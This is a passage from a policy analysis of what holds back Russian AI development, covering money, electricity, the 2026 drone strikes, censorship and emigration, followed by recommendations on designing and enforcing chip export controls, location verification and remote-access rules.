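The chip shortage did far more damage than emigration if the official figure is right, but about the same amount if Fedosova is right. The comparison is crude, because the 84 per cent describes yearly imports and Russia kept the chips it already had, while the formula treats every researcher as equally useful. The comparison also leaves out that emigration makes the chip shortage worse, since a team without experienced engineers gets less work out of the chips it has.

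### Money

Russian AI companies attracted about $30 million of venture funding in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion, To Vima reports. An AI executive in Moscow blamed Russia's isolation, which cuts companies off from investors and confines them to a small home market. Russia's market for AI software was worth 25 billion roubles ($318 million) in 2025, according to bne IntelliNews. Developing GigaChat 4 cost an estimated 4 to 6 billion roubles, between a sixth and a quarter of the market's value.

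The level of venture funding explains why Russia has few AI start-ups, but it matters little to Sberbank and Yandex, which pay for AI out of their own revenue. Sberbank spent more than ten times as much on its stake in the chipmaker Element alone. The combined AI hardware budget of all Russian companies is a more useful measure. In July 2026, bne IntelliNews put it at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. That is less than half a per cent of what Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest that year, so Russia could not have matched the American leaders even with unrestricted access to chips.

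But the budget is large compared with what Russia managed to import. If half of it went on accelerators at $35,000 each and the rest on servers, memory and networks, it would buy 21,000 to 36,000 accelerators. The evidence for 2026 suggests that Russia got 2,000 at most. The article does not explain where the budget figure comes from or what period it covers, though it seems to be one year. Unless the figure is wildly wrong, companies could afford many more accelerators than they could find sellers for. Some of the money goes on weaker hardware instead. The most common accelerator among Russian companies in one survey was Nvidia's A4000, a card for desktop workstations.

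High interest rates raise the cost of whatever companies can buy. A data centre typically takes a decade to recover its initial cost, and TechCentral.ie reports that Russian rates have made many data centre projects unsustainable. For example, a company that borrows $35 million for five years to buy a thousand accelerators would repay $8.1 million a year at 5 per cent interest and $10.7 million at 16 per cent. The higher rate has the same effect as a middleman's mark-up of about a third, and a buyer in Russia may well pay both.

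### Electricity

Russian data centres and cryptocurrency miners together draw about 4 gigawatts, or 2 per cent of the country's electricity, according to www1.ru's *Mining, AI, and Data Centers Begin to Compete for Electricity in Russia* (2026). The Ministry of Digital Development expects data centres to need at least 2 gigawatts more by 2030. bne IntelliNews puts data centre capacity alone at 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, so miners probably use more than half of the 4 gigawatts.

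The electricity shortage is worst around Moscow, which has 75 per cent of Russia's commercial data-centre capacity. Energy companies there have stopped signing new connection agreements for data centres because large customers have already taken or reserved the supply, www1.ru (2026) reported in February. The same article says new power stations are due only between 2027 and 2030. Some other regions have electricity to spare, according to www1.ru's *Russian Data Centers Risk Halting AI Training Due to Energy Shortage* (2025).

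Russia's accelerators need little of this power. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Sberbank's reported 9,000 GPUs would use about 13 megawatts even if all were H100s, or roughly 1 per cent of Russian data-centre capacity. The ministry's extra 2 gigawatts could run 1.4 million H100s, which would cost $50 billion, at least 20 times the hardware budget. Training also does not have to happen near users, and Yandex put its largest supercomputer in Sasovo, a small town in the Ryazan region. Electricity delays projects near Moscow, often by more than a year, but it does not keep Russia from having tens of thousands more accelerators.

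The controls make the power shortage slightly worse, because a company that could replace its old A100s with more efficient chips would get more computing from its existing power connection.

### The October 2026 drone strikes

Between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres, in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. Drones also hit a Sberbank centre and a server farm belonging to the social network VKontakte, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). The sites hit that month held roughly 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that by November Yandex had restored access to about 97 per cent of its cloud customers' affected data and had permanently lost the rest.

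The 11 per cent covers every kind of computing, from email to taxi bookings. What happened to Yandex's three supercomputers matters more for AI. All three were at the Sasovo and Vladimir sites, which shut down completely. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) gives their combined speed as 50.36 petaflops and says it was unclear whether they were damaged. Four specialists who spoke to T-invariant were sure that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered badly. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), which reprints the T-invariant article, explains that a fire can ruin servers it doesn't reach, because the data centres cool them with filtered outside air. Smoke drawn in with that air can leave soot on the circuit boards, and the soot can short-circuit them because carbon conducts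 electricity.

The machines' speed of 50.36 petaflops, measured on a high-precision benchmark, corresponds to about 3,700 A100s. That many A100s could do 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days of training, slightly more than it took to train GigaChat 3 Ultra. They are about as fast as 1,200 H100s. If the machines are beyond repair, drones destroyed as much AI hardware in four days as Russia may import in a year.

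The war caused this damage, but the controls make it last longer. An industry source told the newspaper Kommersant that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive. T-invariant's specialists thought that replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years. The controls are responsible only for the computing lost during the additional wait. If Yandex waits six months instead of the two that Kodik reported for 2024, that loss is 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations across the 3,700 chips, about as much as Sberbank planned for the whole training of GigaChat 4.

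Sberbank and Yandex both released new models in November, but they had probably done most of the training before the strikes. The effect of the strikes on Russian models should therefore appear in 2027.

### Censorship and the state

In May 2024 former president Dmitry Medvedev called the creator of Yandex's assistant Alice a coward because Alice would not answer a question about Ukrainian monuments to the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera. He hinted that Yandex's managers deserved to be labelled "foreign agents", which brings legal restrictions. Developers who face such threats have good reason to make a model refuse any sensitive question. The Atlantic Council cites a 2025 study that found high levels of outright refusal in GigaChat and YandexGPT. In April 2026 a deputy minister, Alexander Shoitov, said AI should have mechanisms to censor both questions and answers.

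The direct computing load of censorship is probably modest, although Dobrynin argues that a tight system would strain Russia's limited processing power. A filter with a tenth of the main model's active parameters, checking every question and answer, would add about 10 per cent to the computation. Censoring the training data takes more work, but developers do it once per model. China has censored its language models since 2023, and its companies still make the best open-weight ones. Censorship may well explain why users rate Russian assistants poorly in conversation, but it can't explain a low score in mathematics.

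The economist Aleksei Kiselev, whose Carnegie commentary bne IntelliNews summarizes, thinks the larger problem is that Russian law does not protect companies from the people in power. He says Russians invent things but fail to turn them into businesses because property rights are weak and courts are not independent. He points to Nebius, a Dutch-based company founded by Yandex founder Arkady Volozh. In 2025 Nebius signed a multi-billion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev argues that no global corporation would sign such a deal with a company in Russia, because it would not want Russian state agencies to see its clients' data.

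Nebius shows that a founder of Yandex could succeed outside Russia, but not that institutions were the reason, because moving to the Netherlands also gave the company legal access to Nvidia's chips, Western banks and foreign customers. Kiselev's argument is stronger for the years before 2022, when Russian companies could buy whatever chips they could afford and still lagged.

### Three countries that can buy Nvidia chips

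Comparing Russia with countries outside the ban gives some idea of what it might have done with free access to chips. Spain and France have economies fairly close to Russia's in size. Kazakhstan's is much smaller, and the country needs American licences for its chip purchases, but its history and institutions are more like Russia's.

| Country | Economy compared with Russia's | AI hardware | Language models |
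|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | – | Sberbank's reported 9,000 GPUs, of unknown type | GigaChat 4, about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations planned |
| Spain | About a quarter smaller | MareNostrum 5, with 4,480 H100s | ALIA-40B, about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| France | About a third larger | 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, announced by Mistral in 2025 | Mistral 4 Large |
| Kazakhstan | About an eighth the size | Two supercomputers with H200s, and 2,400 B300s on order | Kazakh models built on American open-weight ones |

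Spain shows how quickly a country's hardware can improve. In the November 2021 Top500, its fastest supercomputer, MareNostrum 4, reached 6.5 petaflops, less than a third of the speed of Russia's Chervonenkis. By June 2024 its successor in Barcelona had reached 175 petaflops, eight times the speed of Chervonenkis. The EU paid a large share of the cost, which is help Russia would not have had, but Russia is not known to have made a comparable jump since the ban.

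Spain had better hardware than Russia but did not produce a better model. Barcelona's national computing centre trained ALIA-40B, published in January 2025, on about 9 trillion tokens. The centre had plenty of H100s, but it used roughly three quarters as much compute as Sberbank used for GigaChat 3 Ultra. Spanish companies can buy access to American models, so Spain has less need of its own. Russia's isolation gives Sberbank a protected market and a political reason to keep training models.

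Mistral is the best example of what a middle-sized country can do when it has chips, engineers and money. In 2024 the company raised about €600 million in a single round, roughly 20 times the venture funding of all Russian AI companies that year. Yet Mistral 4 Large beat GigaChat 4 by only 6.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a small lead given those advantages. This result comes from a single test, however, and Sberbank ran it.

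Kazakhstan, by contrast, is buying chips before it has strong models of its own. T-invariant warned in October 2026 that after the strikes Russia could fall behind Kazakhstan in the AI race as early as November. That may be true of working supercomputers, but not of language models. Stanford's broad index also places Russia behind Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg, according to 112.ua's *Russia's AI Ambitions Stalled by Putin's Tech Distrust*, but it adds little to this comparison.

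None of the three countries is fighting a war on Russia's scale or has lost as many engineers in a single year. The comparison shows that access to chips transforms a country's hardware within a few years and that hardware alone does not produce a leading model. Because of these differences, though, it is not evidence of how well Russian companies would have used the extra chips.

### What Russia might have had

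Two rough estimates suggest how many accelerators Russia would have bought without the controls. The hardware budget for 2026 would pay for 21,000 to 36,000. If Russian companies ordered as many relative to the size of the economy as Kazakhstan's Freedom Holding did, they would buy about 19,000 B300s, equal to some 48,000 H100s. Both estimates rest on plans, which are often scaled back, and even without the controls, sanctions on Russian banks would have complicated payment. Still, Russia probably got less than a tenth of the accelerators it would otherwise have bought in 2026. A company that bought half of the higher budget estimate, or 18,000 accelerators, in each of two years would have 36,000. If those were H100s, they could complete a frontier-sized training run of 10²⁶ operations in under 90 days.

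The controls explain less of the lag in models. Chinese companies have more money and far more engineers than Russian ones, yet their best open-weight models still trail the leading closed ones by some months. Russian companies would hardly have done better without sanctions. If the Chinese gap is about six months, the controls can account for at most 6 to 18 months of Russia's one- to two-year lag, and for less if emigration and lack of money would have held Russian developers back even without the controls.

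The causes overlap, so their sizes do not add up to a total.

| Cause | Likely size | Main evidence | Would lifting the chip controls remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Over nine tenths of potential purchases in 2026, and at most 6 to 18 months of the lag in models | Budgets compared with imports, and orders in Kazakhstan | Yes for new purchases, though bank sanctions would slow them |
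| Emigration | 8 to 19 per cent of very active developers, and more in some top teams | GitHub profiles and researchers' affiliations | No, because most people left over the war |
| Lack of money | Few start-ups, and a hardware budget under half a per cent of that of four American companies | Venture funding and company budgets | No, but the same budget would buy more |
| Electricity | Delays of a year or more near Moscow, and little effect in regions with a surplus | Refused grid connections | Partly, because newer chips use less power per operation |
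| Drone strikes | About 11 per cent of data-centre capacity, and possibly 3,700 A100s | Company statements and specialists' judgements | No, but repairs would be faster |
| Censorship | Noticeable in conversation, small in mathematics and coding | Refusals by Russian models, and China's success despite censorship | No |
| Weak institutions and low research spending | Much of the lag that existed before 2022 | Flat research spending since 2010, and the T-Platforms case | No |

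## Designing controls for a state like Russia

Controls on another state with money, trading partners and willing middlemen, but no frontier AI company, would probably have much the same effect as in Russia. Large purchases would become hard, and small ones would continue. Officials should first decide which use of the chips they want to prevent, because that determines whether this result is good enough.

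### Which use to deny

Frontier training is the most realistic target, since nothing suggests that any Russian company has had enough accelerators for it.

Mid-sized training runs are much harder to prevent. Controls would have to hold each company below about 400 H100s, or 50 servers, to make a run the size of GigaChat 4's take more than a year. The Indian pharmaceutical company that shipped Dell servers to Russia in 2024 sent about twenty times that many servers in five months.

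Hardware controls are least suited to limiting target recognition in drones, which needs only cheap modules that are useful even in small quantities. An official mainly concerned about drones should therefore not start by restricting data-centre accelerators.

Whatever the official chooses, they should write down beforehand what would count as failure. One possible test is whether any company in the country completes a training run above 10²⁵ operations within three years. Outsiders can estimate the number of operations from a model's size and the amount of training data, as long as companies keep publishing both.

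### Which goods to cover

The ban on Russia applies to chips with clock speeds above 25 MHz, which covers almost every modern chip. American controls on China's access to AI chips are narrower and rely on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A TPP threshold gives chipmakers a reason to design AI chips that fall just below it, which isn't feasible with a 25 MHz limit.

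The broad ban also burdens customs officers and exporters, who have to watch millions of ordinary parts. The allies responded by agreeing on a short list of priority goods, but they compiled it from parts found in wreckage in Ukraine. A better short list for AI would contain accelerators, complete servers, the fast switches that link them, and spare parts. The legal ban can be broad while inspectors spend most of their time on those four categories.

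### Whom to make responsible

The 2022 rule puts the duty on whoever knows the goods are going to Russia, often a trader that made one sale and then stopped trading.

Blacklisting is weak against short-lived companies. It works by deterring banks, suppliers and customers from dealing with a company, so it comes too late if the company has already closed. It costs the government little and does stop suppliers who want to stay in business, but it would have a greater effect on the directors, freight agents, banks and buyers that recur from deal to deal. Two of the Finnish cases, for example, led to the same buyer, Mayak. It was already under EU sanctions, so the unlisted links worth finding were the agents and banks that served it.

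Makers and large distributors are better placed to carry the duty because they can't disappear after one sale. A useful check on a buyer establishes who ultimately owns the company, what it will use the servers for, and where it will put them. For example, the Indian company's H100 servers would together draw about 11 megawatts with cooling if each held eight chips. A seller who received an order that large from a pharmaceutical company could have asked which building had that much power available, and visited it.

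The same question would not have caught an order for one server, and buyers can split a large order among several distributors who do not share sales records. Checks also delay honest customers, and they require sales staff to investigate buyers even though the staff lose commission on any sale they stop. A rule that applied only above, say, 100 accelerators per buyer per year would spare most customers, but distributors would have to report smaller sales to a common register.

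Some of this duty already exists in American law. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in May that this rule still applies, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Sellers therefore have to trace who ultimately owns a customer (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, a 2026 summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring). Russia is on the list of embargoed countries, so a seller needs a licence to supply these chips to a Kazakh subsidiary of Yandex.

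### Checking where the chips are

Location verification is meant to show whether an accelerator is still at its approved site long after the sale, which a check at the point of sale cannot do. In the version that relies on network delay, a computer at a known place sends the accelerator a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an accelerator that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres. A slow reply proves little, since a busy network also causes delays. The test can therefore confirm that an accelerator is near its approved site, but it cannot locate one that has left.

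Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. That is easily enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in Moscow, but it would be less useful in a town on the Kazakh–Russian border.

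The larger weakness is that a smuggler can disconnect the server from the internet. The server then stops responding, but this is a useful warning because the maker knows who bought it and can send an inspector. Eight accelerators going offline might be the result of a power cut, but 640 would justify an inspection. Such a system would probably have flagged the Indian shipments within the first month or two, early enough to stop later deliveries, though it would not have recovered the servers already in Russia.

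Nvidia has the beginnings of this system. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States to run its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software combines data from the server with communication delays and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if all of these were B300s, they would provide roughly 1 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia ships in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News. The requirement would have missed the best-documented Russian shipment, because neither a pharmaceutical company nor a trader is a neocloud.

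The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether it can do more. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who sponsors a tracking bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is credible, though, because Nvidia's own software already offers a voluntary form of tracking.

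### Enforcing abroad

Most companies that supplied Russia were in countries that had not joined the ban. The United States can put pressure on those countries' banks, trade or chip supply.

Pressure on banks has the best record. India's exports of one group of sensitive goods to Russia collapsed within weeks of an American warning to Indian banks. But such pressure may also lead banks to refuse lawful trade, because they cannot tell which payments are safe.

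Pressure on a country's chip supply is a newer approach. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export-control system.

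A licence requirement for Malaysia would have let officials question the buyer of Runli Tech's 80 servers before the servers left the factory, when nobody had yet mentioned Russia. India, Turkey and Serbia, which also appear in the Russian trade, are not among the five, though the commerce secretary can add countries. The rule also restores older licence requirements for three groups of countries. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists Armenia, which belongs to the same customs union as Russia, among these countries.

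This kind of pressure can have serious drawbacks. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect. Countries that wait months for an American licence also have a reason to try Huawei, though Huawei has little to sell them.

A government can also limit quantities. When BIS opened the way for some H200 sales to China in January 2026, it capped their total computing power at half of what the maker ships to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. That cap protects American buyers' supply. A cap based on how many accelerators a transit country's data centres can house would be better for catching smuggling. A country with 3 megawatts of suitable capacity can run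 about 2,100 H100s, so regulators would have reason to question an order for 5,000.

Such a cap would work well for a small country with few data centres. It would not have worked for India, where domestic demand is large enough to hide a thousand servers. Caps also hurt countries that are building data centres for legitimate use, because they order servers before the buildings are ready. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a tiered licensing system worldwide. Four months later, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

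### Renting accelerators to Russians

Until November 2026, a foreign data centre could rent accelerators to a Russian company without breaking American export controls, as long as no chips entered Russia. BIS had concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover computing power supplied over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Sanctions on particular customers, such as Sberbank, were a separate obstacle.

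The November rule was written with China in mind, but it also applies to Russian companies. It covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under an arms embargo. BIS's table of country groups, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, puts Russia in D:5.

The rule requires a licence from anyone who ships advanced accelerators to a data centre knowing that it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to such customers. If the data centre takes on those customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Because the rule depends on the customer's ultimate parent, a Russian company can't avoid it by renting through a Kazakh subsidiary, though it could still try to conceal its role by using a company it does not officially own.

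"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or a group of linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is the combined performance of about 760 H100s. The table shows what a customer could do with that many, using the same assumptions as before.

| Task | Time or scale with 760 H100s |
|---|---|
| Frontier run of 10²⁶ operations | More than ten years |
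| Run the size of GigaChat 4's | About six months |
| Run the size of GigaChat 3 Ultra's | Just under four months |
| Chat service based on GigaChat 3 Ultra | About 30 million people, with ten replies each a day |

The threshold thus keeps Russian companies from training frontier models on rented chips but would let one train a model as large as Russia's best. A company could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected owners. It could not easily combine them for one training run, but it could use them for experiments or for answering customers' queries. If the aim is to prevent mid-sized training runs, the threshold for a state like Russia should be several times lower. The current threshold is probably this high because a lower one would burden data centres that serve thousands of ordinary Chinese businesses, but Russia has far fewer such businesses abroad.

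The rule is also more lenient towards Russians in that BIS will decide licence applications case by case, whereas its policy is to refuse almost all applications to ship accelerators to Russia. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. Data centres that were already serving D:5 customers have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue, which is long enough to finish a training run the size of GigaChat 4's on 1,600 H100s.

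There is no public evidence that a Russian company has rented accelerators abroad on that scale, so the rule would have stopped little so far. Its value is in closing a route before Russians use it. It does not affect a Russian who pays for a foreign chatbot with a Kazakh bank card, because one person's use is far below the threshold. Only the company that runs the chatbot can block that kind of access.

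When a foreign data centre applies for a licence to buy chips, the US government can require it to identify its customers, report what they use and refuse all customers from named countries. The January 2026 rule on chips for China already requires applicants to list remote users who are in Russia, Belarus, Iran and five other places, or whose parent companies are (Federal Register, 2026). The same condition in Kazakhstan's licences would reveal Russian customers below 760 H100s as well as above, which a general threshold can't do. It would also delay the data centre and add work for BIS, which would have to read the reports and occasionally check them in person, because a data centre risks little by submitting a false customer list if nobody might visit.

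### The bills before Congress

Regulations can be withdrawn quickly, as the AI Diffusion Rule was, and Congress is considering putting some of these controls into law. As of 4 December 2026, lawmakers planned to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) wrote that Scott's approval was the last one needed to add them, and expected the full text within days. Neither chamber had yet voted on it.

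| Bill | Main provisions | Likely effect on Russia |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, such as the B300, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restricts Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centres | Small, because selling these chips to Russia is already illegal |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or stock checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Probably the largest of the three, because it would cover chips in countries such as India and Malaysia |
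| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of advanced chipmaking machines, and gives allies 150 days to adopt similar rules | Indirect: Huawei might have even fewer chips to spare |

An unofficial summary of H.R. 6875, a House bill on chip licences, lists Russia as a country "of concern" (Congress Docket's *License requirement for exports of covered integrated circuits to countries of concern*). The bill's final text will determine which countries count. The House has passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

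The Chip Security Act could turn out weaker than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It gives the commerce secretary up to a year to require a security mechanism, and periodic on-site audits would satisfy that requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The objection is sound, because a trader who knows the date can borrow servers for the day, and one who has sold eight servers out of a hundred can say they are being repaired. The commerce department could fix this in its own regulations by requiring surprise visits and a check of serial numbers.

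### When to revise

Controls on a fast-moving technology go out of date even if nobody evades them. The 12 million TPP threshold limits computing power, so faster chips do not weaken it, but better algorithms do. If new methods made each operation three times as effective, 760 H100s would do the work of about 2,300 today. Officials should therefore schedule regular reviews, perhaps once a year, instead of waiting for a scandal. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, which is a good opportunity to propose a lower threshold for countries other than China.

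Governments that impose controls on a state like Russia could track three things between reviews: the mark-up that buyers pay for hardware, how long they wait for delivery, and the largest model that a local company trains. If mark-ups and delays fall, traders have found a new route. If they stay high but the models keep improving, hardware no longer holds developers back, and tighter controls would achieve little. Customs totals are a poorer guide because they fall both when enforcement improves and when traders get better at hiding shipments.

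Dutch exports of sensitive chips to Russia tripled in December 2021, two months before the ban. A government that expects a crisis could start watching for large server orders while the trade is still legal.

### What hardware controls cannot reach

Export controls on chips do not apply to a file that anyone can download, and no government can recall a model once its developer has published it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the parameters of certain models, but BIS never enforced those controls, and the November rule removed the category. Even a strict American ban could not have stopped T-Bank from getting Alibaba's Qwen.

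Embedded modules are hard to control, even though they are physical goods. Nvidia's distributors could ask for an explanation whenever someone orders more than a hundred Jetsons, and record serial numbers so that investigators can trace a module found in wreckage to its first buyer. These measures would expose careless distributors, but they would not stop an agent who buys used modules a few at a time. They would also impose the same paperwork on every school and robotics club. The realistic goal of controls on these modules is to raise prices and force redesigns.

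A chip ban also cannot take away engineers' knowledge of how to train models, but a government can make it easier for those engineers to leave. By the formula for software progress that Tadepalli used, losing another 10 per cent of its AI researchers would slow Russia about as much as losing 12 per cent of its research compute. Easier emigration would also work better alongside chip controls, because researchers who cannot get enough accelerators at home have one more reason to accept a job abroad.

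The Russian case suggests that a visa for such people should be set up quickly and let them work for a local employer at once. About three fifths of the extra moves by Russian programmers had happened by June 2022, so a scheme that takes a year to set up would miss most of them. Emigrants who can't legally take another job have little choice but to keep working remotely for Russian companies. A quick visa might have brought some of Kandinsky's developers to a company with plenty of accelerators and no ties to Sberbank.

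Giving visas to Russian engineers carries risks that chip bans do not. An applicant may be a spy or may have relatives in Russia whom the security services can threaten. These are good reasons to vet people who will work on weapons or at frontier AI companies, but weaker reasons to keep out someone who wants to write software for a bank. Careful vetting also takes time, and the Russian government might respond by stopping its engineers from leaving.

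### The dispute over dependence on China

The Russia Program argues that isolating Russia completely would harm American interests. In its account, Washington had influence over Moscow in 2022 because Russian companies relied on American software that suppliers could withdraw. Microsoft, Oracle and SAP left within months, and Russian developers learned to fear sudden disconnection more than high prices. They are now building on Chinese models instead. It cites a 2024 survey which found that for 30 per cent of companies, "import substitution" meant switching from Western to Chinese software. If the next generation of Russian systems is built on Chinese technology, the United States will no longer be able to influence Russia by threatening to withdraw its own.

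It proposes continuing to block chips with direct military uses but giving Russian civilian developers predictable access to American open-weight models. Developers could rely on these models because nobody can switch them off, and they would then keep working with American tools and standards.

Russia is at war, and its army can download any AI model that a Russian bank can. An intelligence office could use the same model to sort intercepted messages, and a drone maker could use it to write software. Licences that forbid military use would not stop people who are already breaking export laws. Better civilian AI also helps a wartime economy make do with fewer workers.

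The proposal would also give the United States no leverage in a crisis. US influence in 2022 came from the ability to cut Russia off, and The Russia Program recommends open models because the United States cannot cut off access to them. Open models would leave only the softer influence of shared tools and habits, which may be worth something over decades.

As long as Chinese companies publish the best open models, Russian access to American ones would carry limited military risk and give the United States limited influence. An American model of similar quality would add little to what the Russian army already has, and Russian developers would have little reason to switch to it. American open models are already available to download, so a policy for Russia alone could change only the licences, technical support and cloud services around them. If American companies began to publish much stronger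 open models than Chinese companies do, both the influence and the military risk would grow.

Chip sanctions are also only one cause of Russia's growing reliance on China, since T-Bank would have saved money by building on Qwen in peacetime too. That reliance has an advantage for Washington, because controls on China then slow Russian AI as well. Chip controls on a state at war may push it towards China, so officials can expect it to find substitutes there, but this risk is a weak reason to allow chip exports.

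### Which lessons apply to other states

Like Russia, almost any sanctioned state should find it easier to collect modules for drones than thousands of matching accelerators for one training run, and any of them can download a model. Checks by manufacturers, surprise inspections and ownership tests do not depend on the destination. American chip rules already treat several of these states alike. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) notes that the exceptions that let some advanced chips be shipped without a licence are closed to Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Syria as well as Russia.

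Lessons that depend on Russia's geography apply less well to other states. Russia can import goods through the other members of its customs union. A state without such a union has to import servers through its own ports and border posts, which foreign governments can watch more easily. Pressure on transit countries should work better against such a state because there are fewer routes to close.

Ties to China matter even more, because they give Russia middlemen and its most likely replacement for Nvidia's accelerators. A state that Beijing distrusted would have neither, but it could still use downloaded models. Controls would be weaker against a state closer to Beijing than Russia is, especially once Huawei makes enough chips to meet Chinese demand and export the rest.

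A broad coalition matters less for controlling accelerators than for controlling goods that American law reaches less easily, such as machine tools. American law alone seems to have been enough to stop TSMC's direct sales to Russia. Allies were also important for enforcement. Finnish Customs investigated small Finnish companies, which officials in Washington could hardly have done from a distance. If only the United States imposed the controls, European middlemen would risk being blacklisted by the United States but not prosecuted at home.

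Money may be the largest difference. Sberbank can pay a middleman's mark-up and wait six months for delivery. A poorer state might drop out of the market if faced with a 50 per cent mark-up, so controls that only slow Russia could keep that state from getting the hardware at all.
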